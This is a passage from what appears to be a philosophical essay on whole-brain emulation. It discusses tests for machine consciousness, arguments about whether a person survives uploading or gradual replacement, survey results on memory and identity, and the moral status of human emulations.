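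A machine's answers would be better evidence if its designers had never given it such reports to copy. The philosopher Susan Schneider and her collaborator Edwin Turner devised a test for this case. Examiners keep a highly capable AI system in a sealed environment, without internet access and with little information about consciousness or neuroscience. They ask it about ideas that people grasp easily, such as swapping bodies or life after death. One sample question is whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. If it handles these questions well, Schneider and Turner conclude that it is drawing on experience of its own. In Big Think's *Artificial You*, Schneider excludes robots with stock answers and systems that have been "spoon fed" data about how to respond.

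The examiners would have to teach the system enough words to understand the questions but not enough to fake the answers. Udell and Schwitzgebel add that even an untutored system might simply associate deletion with death and death with sadness. Still, its answers would be some evidence, because nobody would have copied them from a conscious person.

Ann's emulation could never take this test, because Ann had talked about dreams and headaches for decades before her scan. Emulating a newborn and raising it without any such talk would be cruel and would only partly solve the problem, because the scan would still copy whatever in a human brain makes body-swapping easy for children to understand.

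### The chip test

Schneider's other proposal, the *chip test*, relies on the report of someone whose brain is still mostly biological. Schneider (2016) imagines an awake patient whose surgeons replace a part of the brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness with a microchip. If some of the patient's visual field disappears, the patient will probably notice, which would be a sign that the chip is made of the wrong material. If engineers tried for years without success, perhaps that material cannot support consciousness. If the chips work, the material is suitable in principle, though a machine made of it would still need the right organisation.

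The procedure resembles the one in Chalmers's fading qualia argument, but Schneider means it as a real experiment. She does not expect the chips to be exact functional copies of the tissue they replace.

Udell and Schwitzgebel object that anyone who would distrust the patient's reports after a full replacement has little reason to trust them shortly before it, an objection Schwitzgebel later made to Chalmers. Changing the theory of introspection doesn't remove the problem. If introspecting an experience requires having it, a patient with a fully silicon brain may not be introspecting at all, and the same may be true in the later stages of the replacement. If introspection can be mistaken, it may be mistaken in those stages too. Udell and Schwitzgebel call this an "audience problem" because people who already trust the fully silicon patient don't need the test, while others have little reason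 to accept its result.

Schneider considered a "sham qualia chip" that fooled its owner, but argued that making one would take a deliberate and expensive effort, so we would know about it. Udell and Schwitzgebel answer that a chip could fool its owner without anyone designing it to. As in Schwitzgebel's model of Joe's mistake, a well-made chip will send the rest of the brain the signals that the tissue would have sent. If it replaces a region that normally hosts the feeling of thirst, the patient will sincerely report feeling thirsty whether or not the chip produces that feeling.

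A report of loss would also be hard to interpret. If the patient says that half her visual field has gone, the chip has probably sent the rest of her brain different signals from the ones the tissue would have sent. A functionalist can therefore attribute the loss to the chip's failure to reproduce the tissue's function, not to its material. Years of failure would be evidence that the material cannot reproduce that function. This would matter to engineers, but it would leave open whether a chip that did reproduce the function would support experience.

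The chip test bears only on consciousness, not on identity or moral status. It assumes that the patient remains the same person throughout. Extending its result from chips to software would take a further step, as it would for Chalmers's argument.

### Questions only the original could answer

In a *personalized Turing test*, the limiting case of the roadmap's level 6a, people who know Ann try to tell whether responses come from her or from her emulation. *The Universe of Minds* (2014) proposes a version in which the original questions the copy right after copying, before the copy has learned anything new. They communicate by text so that the copy's unusual hardware doesn't prejudice the original. The questions cover personal preferences, passwords and other secrets, and recent dreams.

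With present scanning methods, the original Ben would be dead, but he could leave sealed questions and answers behind. A question about the previous night's dream would be a poor choice, because a scan of structure alone would probably miss his most recent memories. Private questions would expose an imitation, such as a program trained on his diary.

*The Universe of Minds* also suggests such a test could indirectly detect consciousness, but the problem of copied reports rules this out. The test is mainly relevant to identity, and mainly for people who think a person survives through continuing memory and character. Even they would need more than a pass, since two emulations of Ann could both pass. Passing might also matter for moral status if that depends on rational agency or relationships, because the emulation could reason with Ann's friends and keep up her friendships.

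### How similar is similar enough?

Level 5 requires less than a personalized Turing test. The emulation's activity only has to be more similar to the original brain's than to any other brain's, which may guarantee very little. Suppose testers put 100 questions to Ann, her sister Clare, a stranger and Ann's emulation. Sixty questions cover what nearly every adult knows, thirty cover things only the two sisters remember, and ten cover things only Ann remembers. The testers count how often the emulation's answers match each person's, and its wrong answers match nobody's.

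| Type of question | Number asked | Matches with Ann | Matches with Clare | Matches with the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Shared by the sisters | 30 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Known only to Ann | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 89 | 88 | 60 |

The emulation resembles Ann more than anyone else, so it reaches level 5 by this measure. It also meets another property that Sandberg and Bostrom list as relevant at that level, keeping "most memories and skills", because it has kept 89 out of 100. But it has lost nine of the ten memories that were hers alone, and these could include her first love and the reason she stopped speaking to her father.

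It would be better to compare Ann with herself. If she took the test twice, a month apart, and gave the same answer to 97 questions, an emulation that matched her on only 89 would be well outside her normal variation. This is closer to the roadmap's suggestion that a model's errors should be smaller than the brain's noise. The comparison still wouldn't show which answers matter most.

The Carboncopies Foundation discussed this difficulty at a workshop in April 2018. *From Brain Preservation to Reconstruction* (Wiley, 2018) reports that Randal Koene asked how much error a model could contain and still count as the same person. Kenneth Hayworth thought that whether an emulation was good enough depended on who was judging, with no further fact to discover. If he is right, a more precise score would describe the losses better but would not reveal a point at which Ann ceased to survive.

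### Matching the brain's activity

Koene also proposed looking for a "neural fingerprint", an objective measurement of brain structure or function that identifies one individual. Researchers could then check whether the emulation had the same fingerprint. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a similar check in which modellers use some recordings of a living brain to build the model and keep others back to test its predictions.

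For a human, such a check would cover only a tiny sample of neurons. No method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once, and single-neuron recordings in people are made in clinical settings and cover only small regions of the brain. Researchers would also have to make the recordings while the person was alive.

The roadmap's short chapter on validation proposes ways to test the models themselves. Modellers could build a "gold standard" version at the highest possible resolution, then simplify it until they noticed a difference. They could also invent a network, produce virtual slices of it, and check whether their software recovered the original wiring.

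At the 2018 workshop, Jonathan Gornet described simplifying a model of a fruit fly neuron that responds to moving lights. When he replaced the detailed branches of the neurons in the model with a single function for each cell, the model's behaviour hardly changed and it ran forty times faster. This is good evidence that the branches matter little to that response. But the method tests only whether removing a detail changes the output, so it cannot detect a detail that matters only to experience.

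Matching activity is therefore indirect evidence of consciousness. If the emulation matched the brain closely, even when experimenters disturbed both, a functionalist would have strong evidence that the emulation was conscious. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving people for possible revival, notes that researchers still disagree about whether matching the brain's dynamics is enough or an emulation might need neuromorphic hardware.

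### Recovering memories

Suppose Ben hid a ring and told nobody, and his emulation tells his widow where to find it. The information must have survived in his preserved brain, and the emulation must have used it. This would be excellent evidence about memory, even if the emulation felt nothing. Hayworth would also take it as evidence about identity, because he argues that only memory carries a person's identity through sleep or anaesthesia. Someone who thinks Ben died with his brain would say that the emulation is somebody else who has Ben's information.

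The test can succeed only if the brain's lasting structure stores memories in a form that a scan could capture. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of neuroscientists on this question, run between August and October 2024. Of the 312 respondents, only 230 finished the survey. The 312 included 33 specialists in the physical basis of memory and 279 people who had contributed to recent meetings of COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference.

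| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the structural basis of long-term memory consist mainly of changes in connections and synaptic strengths, as opposed to molecular or subcellular details? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could scientists in principle read at least one non-trivial memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its biomolecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| How likely is it that a successfully preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | Median 41% |
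| How likely is it that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour, given its brain structure and recordings from other members of its species? | Median 40% |
| How likely would this be with recordings from the same animal? | Median 62% |

The third question assumed that aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the brain chemically before storing it at a very low temperature, had worked perfectly. The median answer was 41 per cent, but answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. The median was 30 per cent among memory specialists and 50 per cent in the conference group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

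The agreement about connections and synapses was also loose. Most respondents thought that reading a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention experiments in which dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions where many synapses form, disappeared when the tissue was cold and returned to the same places when it warmed up. They give this as one reason to doubt that memory depends only on the positions of the spines.

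The percentages are best read as rough impressions. Emulating a brain would require far more information than decoding a few memories, but the respondents considered the two almost equally likely. Only 12.1 per cent of the specialists and 7.3 per cent of the conference group responded. The researchers' affiliations include the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the subject, though the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* reports that doctors were less hopeful about revival, which is more demanding. Some form of it seemed plausible to 27.9 per cent and implausible to 47 per cent.

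Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked when someone would first emulate particular species. The median respondent gave even odds of emulating a roundworm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. These estimates are not about consciousness or personal identity, because the researchers defined an emulation by its internal causes and behaviour and asked respondents to disregard the moral and philosophical consequences.

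### What more neuroscience would settle

Neuroscience could narrow many of these disagreements. If an emulation reproduced an animal's memories, researchers could alter it to find out which features the memories depended on. They could also discover how much detail an emulation needs to reproduce behaviour, whether the brain does anything a computer cannot calculate, and whether chips can do the work of neurons. Someone who rejects emulation because she thinks memories vanish when brain activity stops could learn that she was wrong.

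Suppose two scientists know everything about how Ben's brain worked and agree about everything his emulation will do and say. One is a functionalist, and the other thinks that experience requires living tissue. Watching the emulation will not settle their dispute, because both expect the same behaviour. Studying people can show which patterns of brain activity accompany experience, but in people those patterns always occur in living tissue, so the findings fit both the theory that the pattern is enough and the theory that the tissue matters too. An emulation would have the pattern without the tissue, but its reports of experience would copy Ben's, and both scientists already expect that. They would have to rely on arguments such as Chalmers's, or on judgements about which theory is simpler.

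Knowing everything about the brain would not settle what makes something matter morally either. The two scientists might agree that the emulation reasons and has aims but feels nothing, and still disagree about whether anyone could wrong it.

*Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that agreement about consciousness would not settle the question of identity either. The scientists could agree that Ben's emulation was conscious and on which memories it had kept, and still disagree about whether Ben had survived.

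## Whether the emulation would be the same person

Even if Ann's emulation is conscious and has the same experiences her own brain would have produced, it might not be Ann. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and so has the same kinds of conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers, he would be dead even though the twin lived on.

### What keeps someone the same person

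Many philosophers think that Ann is whoever has the right psychological links to her. Direct memory is too strict a link. In 1785 Thomas Reid described an old general who remembers what he did as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy, which the officer still remembered. If being the same person as someone just meant remembering being them, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy, which is impossible. Psychological continuity avoids this because the memories only have to overlap, so it is enough that the general remembers being the officer and the officer remembered being the boy.

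Some of these philosophers also care what causes the links. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, distinguishes a wide view, which allows any causal route from Ann's earlier mental states to the later ones, from a narrow view, which requires the route to run through a continuing brain or other mental hardware. A route through a scan and a data file satisfies only the wide view. Weber thinks the narrow view has the best claim to be the standard one.

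Others hold the organism account, which says that Ann is a living animal and lasts as long as the animal does. If surgeons moved her brain into another body, most people feel that Ann would go with it, as brain-based accounts say, but the usual organism account implies that she would stay in her original body without a brain. Some supporters reply that the animal goes wherever its brain goes, because the brain sustains the abilities typical of that kind of animal.

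A fourth group thinks identity is a further fact beyond physical or psychological continuity. If Ann has a soul, for example, she goes wherever it goes. The emulation might have her soul or a new one, and it would behave the same way in either case.

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a later being is Ann if it continues her closely enough and more closely than anything else does, so if two candidates tie, neither is Ann.

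| Account | Harmless scan, and the human lives on | Scan that destroys the brain | Gradual replacement inside the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity by any causal route | Human and emulation both qualify | The emulation is the person | The person survives |
| Continuity of the brain | Only the human is the person | The person dies | The person survives, if the part-silicon organ is still the same one |
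| Living organism | Only the human is the person | The person dies | The person survives while the rest of the body lives |
| Soul | Wherever the soul goes | Wherever the soul goes | Wherever the soul goes |
| Closest continuer | The human is the person | The emulation is the person, if close enough | The person survives |

People who expect to survive as software also need to explain what they would then be. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, considers several answers, including an immaterial soul, a computer or part of one, and a pattern. The choice matters because someone who thinks that Ann is an animal and the emulation is a computer has to explain how the same thing could be first an animal and then a computer.

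### The duplication argument

Let A be Ann before her harmless scan on Monday, B the woman who goes home afterwards, and C the emulation. The argument that A cannot be both of them uses only the logic of identity:

1. Suppose that A = B and A = C.
2. Things identical to the same thing are identical to each other, so B = C.
3. If B = C, then whatever is true of B at a given time is true of C at that time.
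4. On Tuesday afternoon B has toothache and C does not.
5. So B ≠ C, and at least one of A = B and A = C is false.

The argument doesn't show which one to give up. But B has Ann's body and brain, and if the computer had failed to start, nobody would have doubted that B was Ann. It is hard to believe that starting a computer in another building could change that. So most people keep A = B and conclude that C is somebody else.

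Chalmers builds an argument for pessimism about uploading on this kind of case. He calls the surviving human BioDave and the emulation DigiDave:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not identical to Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not identical to Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.

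He supports the first premise by pointing out that BioDave would naturally keep Dave's possessions and friends, which seems to be because BioDave is Dave. The second premise is plausible because DigiDave is created in the same way in both cases. If Dave did not survive as DigiDave when his brain was left intact, it seems odd that destroying the brain would let him survive.

### Destroying the original

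Suppose B dies in an accident on Friday. C could then take over B's role, as a son can inherit his father's throne, but if C was not A on Thursday, the accident cannot make C into A. Nothing happens to the program on Friday, and it may not learn of the death for a week.

Someone who thinks that removing the original helps preserve identity will therefore want B gone before C starts, as in the case of Ben, whose brain does not survive his scan. On Nozick's account, Ben's brain continues him more closely than any computer could while it exists, but once it is gone, the emulation is the closest continuer left. Accepting this result means rejecting Chalmers's second premise.

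The drawback of Nozick's account is that it makes an emulation's identity depend on things that have nothing to do with the emulation. If a fuse blows during Ben's scan, the machine might record his brain without destroying it and leave him unconscious in a locked room, while an emulation in another city runs exactly as it would have if the machine had worked. On Nozick's account, this emulation is not Ben, but it would have been if the fuse had held. If the scan does destroy Ben's brain and engineers start two emulations from it, neither continues him more closely than the other. Neither is Ben, then, and he is dead, even though he would have survived if one of the computers had broken down.

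Chalmers mentions another possibility, in which people make emulations from a preserved brain and later revive the brain itself. Suppose that an emulation has lived as Ben for fifty years when doctors revive his original brain. A supporter of Nozick must then make one of three claims, none of which is easy to accept. Either the emulation has just stopped being Ben, or the man who wakes up with Ben's brain is not Ben, or the emulation was never Ben because doctors would revive his brain fifty years later.

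Chalmers thinks an optimist would do better to reply that nondestructive uploading is fission, in which one person divides into two. The emulation and the surviving human would then have an equal claim to be the original person.

### Survival without identity

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined surgeons putting the two halves of his brain into two bodies, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. He could not be both of them, and there was no reason to think he was one rather than the other. But if only one half had survived the operation, he would have said that he had survived with it, and it seemed absurd that he should fail to survive just because the other half survived too.

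Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. In his view, a person who divided into two would be identical to neither of the resulting people, but would have psychological connections and continuity with each of them, which he called relation R. He thought this relation gives people what they want when they want to survive. In ordinary life nobody divides, so relation R and identity occur together and people mistake one for the other.

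Parfit's teletransporter example shows how much a person must accept to hold this view. A machine on Earth records a traveller's cells while destroying them, and a machine on Mars builds a replica out of new matter. Later, an improved machine leaves the traveller alive on Earth, and he can talk to his replica. He then learns that the scan has damaged his heart and that he has only a few days to live. Parfit thought that dying while the replica lived on was about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica would carry on the traveller's life.

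Many people find this incredible. A defender can compare the traveller with somebody who takes a sleeping pill that erases her memory of the previous hour. She knows that her present thoughts will leave no trace in whoever wakes up tomorrow, but she doesn't think she is about to die. The comparison is fair as far as the lost memories go, but the woman who wakes up has the same brain, and anyone who thinks the brain is essential will say that is why she survives.

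Michael Cerullo's *branching identity* is a more ambitious proposal. Wiley and Koene (2016) recommend it in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* and describe it as the idea that a mind can split into several descendants, all with an equal claim to be continuations of it. Ann would continue as both B and C, and neither would be a mere copy.

The duplication argument limits what this can mean. If "Ann carries on as B" means that Ann is numerically identical to B, and the same goes for C, then B = C, which the toothache example shows to be false. So branching must be a weaker relation than identity, in which case Cerullo and Parfit disagree less than they seem to. The philosopher David Lewis kept strict identity by suggesting that where a person divides, there were two people all along, who shared one body and mind until the division. This is consistent,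 but it means that the number of people in Ann's body before her scan appointment depends on whether she keeps it.

Wiley and Koene also compare a person to a book, which is the same book in every copy. Goldwater (2021) takes up this comparison in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* and argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel. Ann could then have as many instances as a novel has copies. He points out that this conflicts with the leading theories of personal identity, which treat the mind as a particular thing. It also fits badly with people's reasons for wanting to survive. B would lose a great deal if someone destroyed her, even if C kept running elsewhere, whereas a novel loses nothing when one of its many copies is burned.

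### The case for surviving gradual replacement

Chalmers's argument for optimism again uses gradual replacement. In his example, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with silicon each month, and Chalmers assumes that Dave stays conscious throughout. Dave₀ is Dave before the first operation, and Daveₙ is the system after n months.

1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is identical to Daveₙ.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave, because identity carries over from each step to the next.
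3. So Dave₁₀₀, who is entirely silicon, is Dave.

Someone who rejects the first premise must say that changing 1 per cent of a brain can end a person's existence. Chalmers then makes the steps smaller, until the critic must say that replacing one neuron can kill someone. Neurons die in everyone all the time, so on that view people might be dying without anybody noticing.

The argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. A critic can therefore say that survival comes in degrees, and that Dave survives fully from one month to the next but hardly at all over the hundred months. Chalmers answers that there is no good reason to think Dave is slowly dying, since the matter in ordinary brains is also replaced over a lifetime.

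He also argues that Dave survives gradual replacement if Dave stays awake throughout. Replacing a few neurons does not interrupt consciousness from one moment to the next, so the process as a whole does not interrupt it either. Dave therefore has a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end, and as long as that stream continues, the same person is still there. This is the strongest part of the case for gradual replacement, but it does not apply to Ben, whose stream of consciousness stopped before anyone sliced his brain.

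To reach cases like Ben's, Chalmers speeds the process up. If Dave can survive replacement over years, he can presumably survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds. The limit is *instant uploading*, in which technicians replace the whole brain at once:

1. Dave survives as Dave₁₀₀ in gradual uploading.
2. If Dave survives as Dave₁₀₀ in gradual uploading, he survives as DigiDave in instant uploading.
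3. So Dave survives as DigiDave in instant uploading.

This conclusion contradicts the pessimistic argument's, so at least one of the two arguments is unsound. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is to deny the second premise, because the half-replaced brains along the way may carry Dave's identity from the old material to the new. His own instincts favour optimism, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan and considers gradual uploading the safest kind.

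### Whether scanning is any worse than gradual replacement

Many people would accept gradual replacement but refuse a scan. In a 2012 passage that Wiley and Koene quote, Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider gave one reason to doubt that a person would survive a scan. They treat a person as an underlying thing that has mental properties. To survive, this thing would have to get from the brain to the computer without passing through the space between them, which they call "oddly discontinuous" motion.

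Wiley and Koene answer that gradual replacement involves jumps too. An artificial neuron cannot occupy the same place as the neuron it replaces, so that neuron's function moves by about 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres. They note that over billions of neurons these jumps add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. The total is irrelevant, because each function moves only a tiny distance. But Corabi and Schneider still need to explain why Ann could survive billions of these small jumps but not a single jump across a room.

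Their main argument is that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy either both preserve the person or both fail to. To make the comparison fair, they imagine that the scan is used to build a brain of artificial neurons rather than software on an ordinary computer, and that this brain is atom for atom the same as the one gradual replacement would have produced.

1. Scan-and-copy gives the same result as replacing every neuron at the same instant, except that the new brain is further from the old one.
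2. Distance makes no difference to who somebody is.
3. Instant replacement gives the same result as gradual replacement, except that it is faster.
4. Speed makes no difference to who somebody is.
5. So either people survive both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy, or they survive neither.

Replacing 10,000 neurons a second would take about 100 days, and replacing a million a second would take a day. If speed matters, so that Ann survives the slower procedure but not the faster one, then somewhere between those speeds there is either a sharp cut-off, where one more neuron a second kills her, or a range in which the result is partly Ann and partly someone new. Wiley and Koene find both possibilities absurd. They also think it would be suspicious if the safe speeds and distances happened to be those that feel gradual or close to creatures of human size. They think the simplest conclusion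 is that neither speed nor distance matters, and they lean towards saying that people would survive both procedures.

They deny that this is a version of the paradox of the heap. Everyone agrees that a heap differs from a single grain, but here people dispute whether the two ends of the scale differ at all.

Their argument relies heavily on the two procedures having identical products, but this supports their conclusion less than they suppose, because identity depends on history as well as the result. A perfect forgery could match a painting atom for atom and still not be the one the artist painted. Weber similarly argues that a future person with no causal connection to him would not be him, even if that person were a perfect duplicate of his future self.

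Weber thinks the two histories differ in *immanent causation*, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states. A tree is here today partly because it was here yesterday. If someone reassembled one of Michelangelo's statues from its dust, with every grain back in place, the result would be a replica, because the statue's own earlier states would not have produced it. Objects can survive a slow exchange of parts because the parts already in place do most of the causing at each stage, and each new part has time to become one of them. When all the parts are replaced at once, the new parts do all the causing from the start.

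### Changing the size and speed of the steps

Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 equal parts, in which a new part becomes an old part after three units of time. The level of immanent causation is the proportion of old parts among those producing the object's next state. When one part is replaced per unit of time, three parts are always new, so the level is 97 per cent. It falls to 85 per cent when five parts are replaced per unit of time, and to 70 per cent when ten are.

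Wiley and Koene vary only the speed of replacement. Applying Weber's rule to other cases shows that the size of each step matters separately.

| Parts replaced at each step | Time between steps | Time to replace everything | Lowest level of immanent causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit | 100 units | 97% |
| 10 | 10 units | 100 units | 90% |
| 50 | 50 units | 100 units | 50% |
| 10 | 1 unit | 10 units | 70% |
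| 1 | 0.1 units | 10 units | 70% |
| 1 | 0.01 units | 1 unit | 0% |
| 100 | None | Instant | 0% |

Replacing half the object at once brings the level down to 50 per cent, even if the second half is replaced much later. Replacing one part at a time doesn't help if the process finishes before any new part has become an old one. So if Weber is right, gradual and instant replacement really do differ, and Wiley and Koene's third step, that they differ only in speed, is false.

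The weak point is how long a new part takes to become an old one. Weber assumes only that this takes some time. The procedure that replaces a million neurons a second finishes in a day. If an artificial neuron belongs to the brain after working for a second, only about a million of the brain's 86 billion neurons are new at any moment, or 0.001 per cent, and the level of immanent causation hardly drops. If it takes a week, every neuron is still new when the same operation ends, and the level is zero. It is hard to think of an experiment that would measure how long the process takes.

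Suppose instead that the artificial neurons share the work of the biological ones for a month, and then surgeons switch off all the biological neurons at once. The artificial neurons should count as old parts by then, so the sudden switch should do no harm. This counts against the view that speed itself matters, but it fits Weber's view that speed is only a rough guide to what is causing what.

Weber accepts that his view leads to either a sharp cut-off or borderline cases. He replies that everyone faces the same choice about trees and cars, so it isn't a special objection to a view about people. Half-surviving seems impossible because people try to imagine it from the inside, and nobody can picture a borderline case of having an experience. This may only reflect a limit on what people can imagine.

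Weber's conclusion still depends on the narrow view, or something like it. When technicians slice Ben's brain and run a model of it, Ben's earlier mental states cause the emulation's through microscopes and a data file. Someone who accepts the wide view will say that this connection is enough. Weber claims only that it is reasonable to treat the two procedures differently, and he has shown this. Wiley and Koene's argument, like Chalmers's about consciousness, would also need a further step to extend it from artificial neurons to software.

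### Self-concern and identity

To pass the roadmap's test for personal identity, an emulation must be a proper object of "prudentially rational self-concern", the concern people have for their own futures. The words "proper" and "rational" matter because a person may look forward to waking up as software and be mistaken.

Suppose Ann learns, the night before her harmless scan, that the emulation will spend its first hour in agony unless she pays $1,000. If Ann will be only the surviving human, and not the emulation, she may pay out of kindness, as she might for a stranger. If Parfit is right, she has the same sort of reason to pay as she has to ask a dentist for an anaesthetic.

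Self-concern differs from identity in three ways. Ann can be identical to at most one of B and C, but she could rationally have self-concern for both. She might have less of it for an emulation with half her memories, whereas identity, as most people understand it, does not come in degrees. Identity is also symmetric, so if Ann is C then C is Ann, but self-concern applies only to the future. On Monday Ann can dread what will happen to C, but C cannot dread what has already happened to Ann.

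A person can also continue to exist with little left to be concerned about. On the organism account, a man in a permanent coma is still the same man, but he has no future experiences to hope for or fear. So an emulation could pass the roadmap's test without being the person scanned, and a living body could fail it even though it is still the person. The test will not persuade anyone who thinks self-concern is rational only towards oneself, because they will want to know who the emulation is before deciding how to feel about it.

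### A dying patient's choice

Suppose that Ben has two weeks to live, and his doctors offer a scan that will destroy his brain and will certainly produce a conscious emulation with his memories. Let p be the probability he gives to the view that this would be survival, or as good as survival. Let E be the value to him of the emulated life if it is his, and R the value of his remaining two weeks. If he thinks only of himself, he should accept when

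p × E > R.

If the emulation would live for twenty years, with days as good as his, he should accept if p exceeds 14/7,305, or about 0.2 per cent. Even someone who strongly doubts that the emulation would be him might therefore accept. A healthy man with twenty years left should refuse the same offer however optimistic he is, because at best he would exchange twenty years for another twenty.

The calculation changes if the emulated life might be a bad one. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* that an emulation could end up on a system controlled by someone who does not care about its interests, and that this should worry people more if they think the emulation would be them. An optimist might therefore expect to live that bad life, which could be much worse than the two weeks a pessimist fears losing.

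Ben could instead ask technicians to preserve his brain whole after he dies. He would give up none of his two weeks, though some information may be lost before preservation begins. McKenzie and colleagues write that the best preservation would begin before legal death, which no jurisdiction they know of allows. Chalmers compares reviving a preserved brain to waking someone from a long coma, which nearly everyone would count as survival. He also notes that people's views about uploading may affect what instructions they should leave. A pessimist, for example, could ask to be revived if that ever becomes possible, and scanned only if it does not.

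*From Carbon to Silicon* (Taveira 2025) describes a patient with hours to live who must choose between a brain scan, after which a computer will run a new brainless body, and a dangerous transplant of her brain into such a body. Taveira makes a case that she would survive through the scan. Suppose that the transplant works 30 per cent of the time and the scan 95 per cent, and that she would certainly survive a successful transplant. She should then choose the scan if she thinks there is more than about a 32 per cent chance (0.30/0.95) that the person who results from a successful scan would be her. On the usual organism account, neither procedure would save her, because the organism dies in both.

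Parfit would object to p, because using it assumes that survival is a hidden fact, like the result of a blood test that has not come back. If Parfit is right, Ben has nothing more to learn about his survival once he knows that the emulation will have his memories, his character and his plans for the garden, and that his brain will be gone. He only has to decide how much he cares about the brain.

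### What philosophers and practitioners believe

In autumn 2020, the organisers of the PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. The survey included questions about mind uploading, described as "brain replaced by digital emulation", and about a teletransporter that uses new matter. Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues surveyed people who work in biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them. They asked whether an emulation done as well as possible would be a genuine revival, and received 22 responses from 46 invitations.

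| Group and question | Survival | Not survival | Other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, teletransporter | 555 (35.2%) | 631 (40.1%) | 390 (24.8%) |
| Philosophers, mind uploading | 279 (27.5%) | 551 (54.2%) | 187 (18.4%) |
| Biostasis practitioners, emulation | 16 (73%) | 5 (23%) | 1 (5%) |

Only a random sixth of the philosophers were asked to answer the uploading question, but others could volunteer. The volunteers do not seem to have distorted the result much. Among those asked, 24.7 per cent chose survival and 51.7 per cent death, compared with 25.0 and 49.4 per cent among everyone, including volunteers. The totals behind these percentages include people who skipped the question or did not know the issue.

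These answers reflect views about consciousness as well as identity. A philosopher who thinks no computer can feel anything has a reason to answer "death" even if she thinks survival requires only psychological continuity. In the same survey, 43.7 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, compared with 27.5 per cent who thought people would survive uploading, and only 39.2 per cent accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious. The teletransporter question is a better test of opinions about identity alone, because the teletransporter produces a living human being. Philosophers were much more evenly divided on that question.

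Philosophers' answers about whether a person survives teletransportation vary with their theories of personal identity. Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, supporters of a psychological view chose survival over death by 67 to 22 per cent. Supporters of a biological view chose death by 70 to 12 per cent, and supporters of a further-fact view chose death by 47 to 33 per cent.

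Of the 22 practitioners, 13 mostly or fully expected an emulation to be a revival with continuity of experience, three leaned that way, one was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected it not to be. The sample is tiny and includes people whose careers depend on revival being possible. Anyone with no interest in biostasis for themselves could give the answer they imagined an acquaintance who had signed up for it would give, so some answers may be guesses about another person's opinion. McKenzie and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of people interested in cryonics, the preservation of the dead at very low temperatures, in which only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

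All these opinions are reactions to imagined cases. According to *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, experiments appear to confirm an old suspicion that people make contradictory judgements about such cases, which has led many philosophers to distrust the cases. Real emulations would not necessarily provide better evidence, because their opinions about identity, like their other reports, could be copied from the original person. One of the practitioners remarked that a faithful emulation of someone keen on emulation would still be keen, while a sceptic's emulation would probably be unhappy to learn what it was running on.

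## What a human emulation would be owed

If a sceptic's emulation was unhappy to learn what it was running on, it might have a complaint against its makers, even if it was not the same person as the sceptic. Whether it did would depend on its moral status. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, explains moral status by comparing a pile of pebbles with a dog. Someone who kicks over another person's pyramid of pebbles may wrong that person but cannot wrong the pyramid, because nothing can go well or badly for it. Someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog, even if its owner gave permission. Ann's permission is therefore enough for people to do what they like with her emulation if it is like the pebbles, but not if it is like the dog.

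### What gives a being moral status

Philosophers have proposed several grounds of moral status. They agree about most human beings but not about an emulation that feels nothing.

| Ground | What a being needs | If the emulation feels what Ann would feel | If it feels nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Experiences that feel good or bad | It has a human's moral status | It has none |
| Rational agency | The ability to choose aims and act for reasons | It has a human's moral status | It has the same status, unless agency requires consciousness |
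| Interests | A life that can go well or badly for it | It has a human's moral status | It depends on whether a frustrated aim can be bad for something that feels nothing |
| Social relations | A place among friends, relatives or citizens | It depends on who accepts it | It depends on who accepts it |

Different grounds for moral status support different duties, even to a conscious emulation. Suppose an employer edits Ann's emulation so that it loves sorting invoices and wants to do nothing else. If only pleasure and pain matter, the edit may be an improvement. If rational agency matters, the employer has done something terrible, because he has replaced the aims Ann chose with his own. A view based only on relationships would protect an emulation whose friends visit every week but not one that a stranger runs in secret, even though the second needs protection more.

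*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) describes the dispute over consciousness and moral status as far from settled. Some philosophers think consciousness is enough for moral status, others think it is necessary, and others deny both.

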